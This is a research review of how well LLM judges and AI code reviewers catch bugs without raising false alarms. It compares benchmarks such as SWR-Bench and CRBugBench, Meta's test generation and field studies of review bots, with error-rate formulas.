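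The filter looks worse once the labels are corrected. Only 58 of the 195 rejections were of programs with no known defect, and the filter reversed 30 of them. Another 32 reversals accepted programs that Farrag later found to be defective. Counting the 11 inserted bugs, 43 of the filter's 73 reversals accepted a faulty program. This count is rough, because some of the defects are obscure and Farrag settled these labels after seeing the results. But it suggests that the filter suits judges whose rejections are mostly unfounded, since reversals can do more damage when a judge is more often right to reject.

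The filter did about as well with the specification's examples as with the benchmark's tests. Most of the reversals came from comparing the two programs' outputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. A team without a good test suite could therefore use the same method. But the inputs must be valid. On some QuixBugs tasks that involve graphs, the generated inputs had the wrong format, and at least five reversals depended on those inputs.

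Asking a model to imagine the comparison seems to help much less. In *CIVER*, Song, Haque and colleagues (2026) tried a prompt inspired by the filter on comments about real pull requests. It reduced false findings per pull request from 2.14 to 1.92, but it also reduced the share of valid findings kept from 58% to 54%.

### Tests written to fail

Unlike the filter, which starts from a judge's objection, the method in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* starts from a failing test, so it can find bugs that no reviewer has noticed. Its "catching" tests pass on the old code and fail on the proposed change. Most automatically generated tests instead pass when first written and protect the code against later mistakes.

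Generating many tests for every change would be expensive, so a separate model first picks out the changes most likely to cause a serious failure. Meta then writes the tests in two ways. One treats the change as if it were a mutant of the old code and looks for a test that tells the two apart. The other has more steps:

1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from its code, title and summary.
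2. The model lists ways in which an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong.
3. It makes mutants of the old code that contain those mistakes.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutants.
5. Meta runs the tests on the actual change and keeps any that fail.

The table compares these two methods with two that never see the change.

| Method | Tests written | Tests that failed only on the new code | Changes with at least one such test |
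|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests of the old code | 4,499 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Tests that catch mutants of the old code | 754 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Treat the change as a mutant | 1,621 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Infer the purpose and the risks | 811 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Most of these failures come from intended changes, so language models sort them first. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 receive the test, the error it produced, the change and its inferred purpose, and rate how likely the new behavior is to be unintended. This is easier than judging whether a whole program is correct, because the judge considers one specific difference in behavior.

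Fixed rules provide a second assessment of test failures. They mark a failure as a likely false alarm if, for example, the test requires a function to be called a certain number of times, which is an internal detail of the code. They treat a failure as more serious if the engineer meant only to reorganize the code, since that shouldn't change its behavior.

In a sample of 600 failures, the models were right more than 98% of the time when they gave a failure the lowest scores, marking it as a false alarm. The researchers point out that this isn't impressive in itself, because almost all the failures were false alarms. The important result to them was the 70% cut in human review. They believe it discarded no real bugs, but they don't report a measurement of this.

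People chose which of the remaining failures to raise with engineers. They sent 41 short messages, each asking whether a change in behavior was intended, such as a condition that used to be true and was now false. Eight of the 41 changes were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. The method's false acceptance rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many bugs it missed.

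### How much one generated test can settle

A failing test can correct a false acceptance if the test is right about what the program should do. A passing test can correct a false rejection if it covers the behavior in dispute. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* shows how hard it is to get such tests automatically. The researchers built a reviewer that had no access to the official tests and worked in stages:

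1. Reject the submission if it changes no code.
2. Reject it if the change introduces an error that can be detected without running the program.
3. Have a model write a test from the issue and the change, and keep the test only if it fails on the old code because the requested behavior is missing. Accept the change if it passes and reject it if it fails.
4. If there is still no decision, ask Llama 3.1 8B five times and take the majority answer, which may be "uncertain".

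On 121 changes, this reviewer rejected 76% of the wrong ones and 66% of the correct ones, so it was only slightly better than rejecting changes at random. Most cases reached the last stage, and Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections.

The generated tests did little to distinguish wrong changes from correct ones. Of the changes that failed their test, 82% were wrong, but so were 70% of those that passed. The sample is tiny, however. The first three stages decided 36 cases, and about 15 of those were submissions that changed nothing, so the percentages probably represent 9 of 11 failing changes and 7 of 10 passing ones.

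Some of the generated tests were too strict, and others were incomplete. For one Django issue, the test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's change, as it should for a correct fix, but it covered only part of the required behavior. The reviewer accepted the change, but it failed the official tests.

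## Do these results carry over to real code review?

These results carry over only in part. Judges find a much smaller share of the bugs in real changes than in short functions. Farrag's judges caught 99% of the bugs inserted in short functions. In one benchmark of real changes, the best recent reviewer found 72% of the known bugs, and in another the best found about a third. Few studies measure false alarms on real changes, but those that do suggest that false alarms are common.

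### How common are bugs?

A judge with fixed error rates can be useful or a nuisance, depending on how many of the programs it reads are buggy. With corrected labels and the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix, Farrag's six judges accepted 0.8% of buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of correct ones. Here is what those rates mean for 100 programs:

| Buggy programs | Bugs caught | Correct programs rejected | Rejections that are mistaken |
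|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 85% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 35% |
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 12% |

In general, if a share $w$ of the programs are buggy, $\alpha$ is the false acceptance rate and $\beta$ the false rejection rate, then

$$\text{share of rejections that are mistaken} = \frac{(1-w)\,\beta}{(1-w)\,\beta + w\,(1-\alpha)}.$$

These judges make more mistaken rejections than correct ones when fewer than about 5.6% of the programs are buggy. The result also depends heavily on the labels. Without the correction for the 79 defective programs, 59% of rejections would count as mistaken when 10% of the programs are buggy.

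For changes written by coding agents, Shen and colleagues estimate $w$ at 16.7%, based on the share of passing Django changes that failed stricter tests. In their study, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones. At those rates, out of 100 changes it would reject about 9 of the 17 wrong ones and about 5 of the 83 correct ones. About a third of its rejections would be mistaken, about the same share as for Farrag's judges when 10 programs in 100 are buggy.

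The bigger difference is in what gets through. Among the changes Opus accepted, 8.8% would still be wrong, compared with about 0.1% of the short functions that Farrag's judges would accept at 10 buggy in 100. (Some of those wrong changes may break only rules that the bug report never stated.)

### What a pull request adds

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, with a title and a description. Other programmers comment on it, the author revises it, and eventually someone merges or closes it.

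The edits usually span several files, and their correctness may depend on files they don't touch. The description explains what the author wanted to do but rarely lists the project's conventions or everything that must keep working. The reviewer also writes comments instead of a verdict. A comment can be right, wrong, or right but unwanted, so the false rejection rate has no simple equivalent.

Finding bugs is only part of code review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a Microsoft study in which only 15% of review comments pointed to possible defects. It also cites a study of the Mozilla project in which, in 54% of reviews, the reviewers missed bugs in changes they approved. A model that misses many bugs in pull requests may therefore compare well with human reviewers.

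### Clean changes and changes that needed work

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the pull-request benchmark closest to the matched pairs used for short functions. It has 500 pull requests that human reviewers wanted changed and 500 clean ones, from 12 popular Python projects. The clean ones drew no substantial request for changes, and the researchers removed any that they could link to a later fix. Pull requests in the two groups are similar in size, averaging about six or seven files, so a model can't tell the groups apart by length.

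Every comment on a clean pull request counts as a false alarm, as does any comment on the others that doesn't match a change the reviewers wanted. These results are for a tool called PR-Review, running on four different models:

| Model | Wanted changes found | Wanted changes to behavior found | Findings that matched a wanted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 65.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 44.5% | 14.1% |
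| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 40.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 19.7% | 37.5% | 14.9% |

The second column is the closest to a bug detection rate, because most of the other changes concern structure or style. About five in six findings matched nothing the human reviewers wanted, although some may have been valid points that the reviewers missed.

In the published figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported about 1.34 problems per pull request that needed changes and about 1.30 per clean one. The number of problems it reports is therefore almost useless for telling whether a pull request needs changes. Most of the security reviewers tested on SecPRBench likewise reported nearly as many problems after a repair as before it.

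The researchers inspected 100 false alarms about the code's behavior and attributed 48 to the tool not accounting for the surrounding code. In one, the tool warned that unpacking a variable could cause an error, but the same change already ensured that the variable had a safe type. In another 17, the tool flagged an edit as risky just because it was large, and 16 were too vague to act on.

Repeated reviews found more problems but also produced more false findings. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash ten times on each pull request and had it merge the reports. This raised the share of wanted changes it found from 13.9% to 30.4%. The share of findings that matched a wanted change stayed at about 17%, but because there were more findings in total, the number of false ones per pull request roughly doubled, from about 0.65 to 1.4. Dong saw the same trade-off on short programs.

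### Bugs traced back to the change that introduced them

Two benchmarks from late 2026 start with a bug that someone later fixed and work backward to the pull request that introduced it. The reviewer sees that pull request without being told about the bug.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, both with a single reading and with a method that has the model criticize and revise its own review. The best two, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of the bugs when they revised their reviews. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1%, although model graders rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that looked only at whether its comments seemed sensible would badly overestimate its ability to find bugs.

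*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents the larger benchmark, CRBugBench, which has 1,000 tasks from public projects and 800 from two private codebases at a large company. In half of the public tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, people found it only after the merge. The agents could search the whole codebase and run code. They ranked their findings by severity, and a bug counted as found if it appeared among the first five.

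This table averages the two halves of the public set:

| Model | Bug is the first finding | Bug is in the first five | Findings per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3% | 71.9% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.8% | 58.3% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.6% | 57.3% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.2% | 47.7% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.3% | 33.0% | 2.9 |

On the main measure, Opus 5 scored 24 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier. The gap is only 6 points if just the first finding counts. Opus 5 also listed nearly three times as many findings. The extra ones included many real bugs, but CRBugBench has no clean changes and doesn't measure how many findings were wrong, so we can't tell how much of the gain came with more false alarms.

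Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is more useful to a team that already reviews its code, because it would otherwise have merged those bugs. However, the models may have seen some of the public projects and their fixes in training. On the private code, performance was up to 25.5% lower. Training data may explain some of that drop, but only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% of the public ones. Yang and colleagues calculate that this difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop.

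The two benchmarks are closer than they seem. GPT-5 mini was tested on both, and it found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that people found after merging. The gap between a third and 72% probably comes mostly from newer models and from including bugs that human reviewers had already noticed.

Yang and colleagues also found that agents were less likely to catch bugs in larger changes and in changes that mixed code, tests and configuration. Agents were worse at reviewing bug fixes than new features, perhaps because they focused more on whether the fix worked than on what else it broke. They sometimes believed a misleading description or comment. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and even Opus 5 ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps.

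### Inserted bugs in pull requests

No benchmark seems to insert subtle bugs into a large set of real pull requests and report both missed bugs and false alarms. The closest is *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), which uses 30 pull requests on copies of ten open-source projects. Ten of the pull requests are new, and the other 20 come from an earlier study by the same author. Each adds a small feature in the project's style. Twenty-five contain planted defects, such as a function renamed without updating the code that calls it, and five are clean. But the study is about how well agents repair the defects, and five clean changes are too few for a useful false alarm rate.

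Zhou's test on the X-ray toolkit measured both missed defects and false alarms, and its results are more encouraging than those from benchmarks of accidental bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol caught nearly all of the inserted defects, though it also objected to more than half of the sound changes. The low detection rates in CR-Bench-v2 and CRBugBench may therefore reflect the type of bug as well as the size of the codebase. The bugs in those benchmarks had survived the programmers' own checks, and half or more had also survived human review.

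### What developers do with the comments

Field studies show how people respond to model reviewers in ordinary work, but not how many bugs the reviewers miss. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines 31,073 comments by the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit that received a reply, from 239 public projects between September 2023 and September 2025. The researchers checked a model against their own labels, then used it to sort most of the replies.

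| Developer's response | Share of answered comments |
|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion | 36.4% |
| Raised it with colleagues | 7.3% |
| Rejected it because the problem didn't exist | 24.4% |
| Rejected it because the code was deliberate or a matter of taste | 23.6% |
| Rejected it as already handled or out of scope | 8.3% |

Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, but fewer than half of those rejections were for nonexistent problems. In one such case, CodeRabbit flagged an endless loop when loading pages of questions, and the developer explained that the server controls when loading stops, which the changed lines didn't show. Another rejected comment recommended error handling in a prototype whose author had left it out on purpose. That resembles the added requirements in Jin and Chen's data, except that this comment might be good advice at a later stage.

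The 56.3% rejection rate covers only the CodeRabbit comments that developers answered. The same projects received 332,693 CodeRabbit comments in total, and more than 90% got no reply. Developers may have fixed the code without replying, or ignored comments they disagreed with. Acceptance among the answered comments rose by about half a percentage point a month.

In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) found a much higher figure at one company, where developers accepted 73.8% of a review bot's comments. The difference from CodeRabbit could come from the tool, the company's habits or the way each study counted. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between closing a comment thread, applying an edit and repairing the problem. An acceptance rate may therefore include harmless edits and failed repairs.

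The bot didn't clearly save time. The average pull request took 5 hours 52 minutes to close before the bot was introduced and 8 hours 20 minutes afterward. Closing times rose from 2 hours 48 minutes to 4 hours 38 minutes in one project and fell from 6 hours 6 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes in another, so other changes at the company may have mattered more than the bot.

A controlled experiment described by Yang and colleagues gives firmer evidence. Expert developers who received model-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they took just as long. The reviews had drawn their attention to the places the model commented on.

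### Choosing between missed bugs and false alarms

OpenAI decided to let its reviewer miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues explain that people stop using a noisy reviewer, and a reviewer nobody uses catches nothing. They want each comment to have a positive expected value. If $p$ is the chance that a comment is correct, $S$ the cost that a correct comment saves, $V$ the cost of checking it and $F$ the additional harm of a false alarm, the value is

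$$pS - V - (1-p)F,$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}.$$

Suppose catching a bug early saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five minutes in distraction. A comment is then worth making if its chance of being correct is above 15/65, or 23%. When 10 programs in 100 are buggy, 65% of the rejections by Farrag's judges are correct, well above this threshold. When only one in 100 is buggy, about 15% are correct, and the judges would waste more time than they saved. If catching a bug could save a week, though, even a 1% chance of being correct would justify the comment.

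When OpenAI uses a judge to train a coding model, it makes the opposite choice and prioritizes catching as many mistakes as possible, because no person has to read the false alarms. The judge can also see extra information about the task, so it has to guess less about what the author intended. A single error rate isn't enough to determine whether a judge is good enough for both jobs.

In OpenAI's own codebase, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was lower for pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding system Codex (46%) than for those written by people (53%). Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed, and it found a larger share of them in human-written code. The bugs in the two kinds of code may not be equally hard to find, so this doesn't prove that a model is worse at catching its own mistakes.

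GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code. Few other changes to a reviewer improved both. But OpenAI didn't report the effects of codebase access and code execution separately.

### Where the short-function results are untested

Studies of pull requests support some of the findings from short functions, but the evidence is uneven. Farrag's judges nearly always named the inserted bug when they rejected a program. In Shen and colleagues' Django study, the judges also named the defect that the stricter tests check for in most of their rejections of wrong changes, according to two models that classified the rejections. The agents in SecPRBench did much worse, often identifying the right file but blaming the wrong mechanism.

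Judges' objections to correct code also look familiar. Most of the 27 false alarms in the Django study concerned behavior that the official fix shares, so the judges were applying requirements the project's maintainers hadn't set.

There is slight evidence that unconventional code also causes trouble in real code review. Zeng and colleagues attributed 13 of their 100 false alarms to the tool's unfamiliarity with a project's conventions. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the tool objected to `S.true`, which looks like an odd way to write `True` but is the library's standard form. Nobody has compared usual and unusual versions of the same correct change, so the size of the effect is unknown.

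Farrag found that judges reject more correct code when asked for an explanation and a fix, but this result is also untested on pull requests. Most review tools always write explanations, so they provide no verdict-only condition for comparison. More generally, of the 42 studies of software judges that He and colleagues had found by August 2025, 27 tested judges on newly generated code and only five tested them on changes to existing code.
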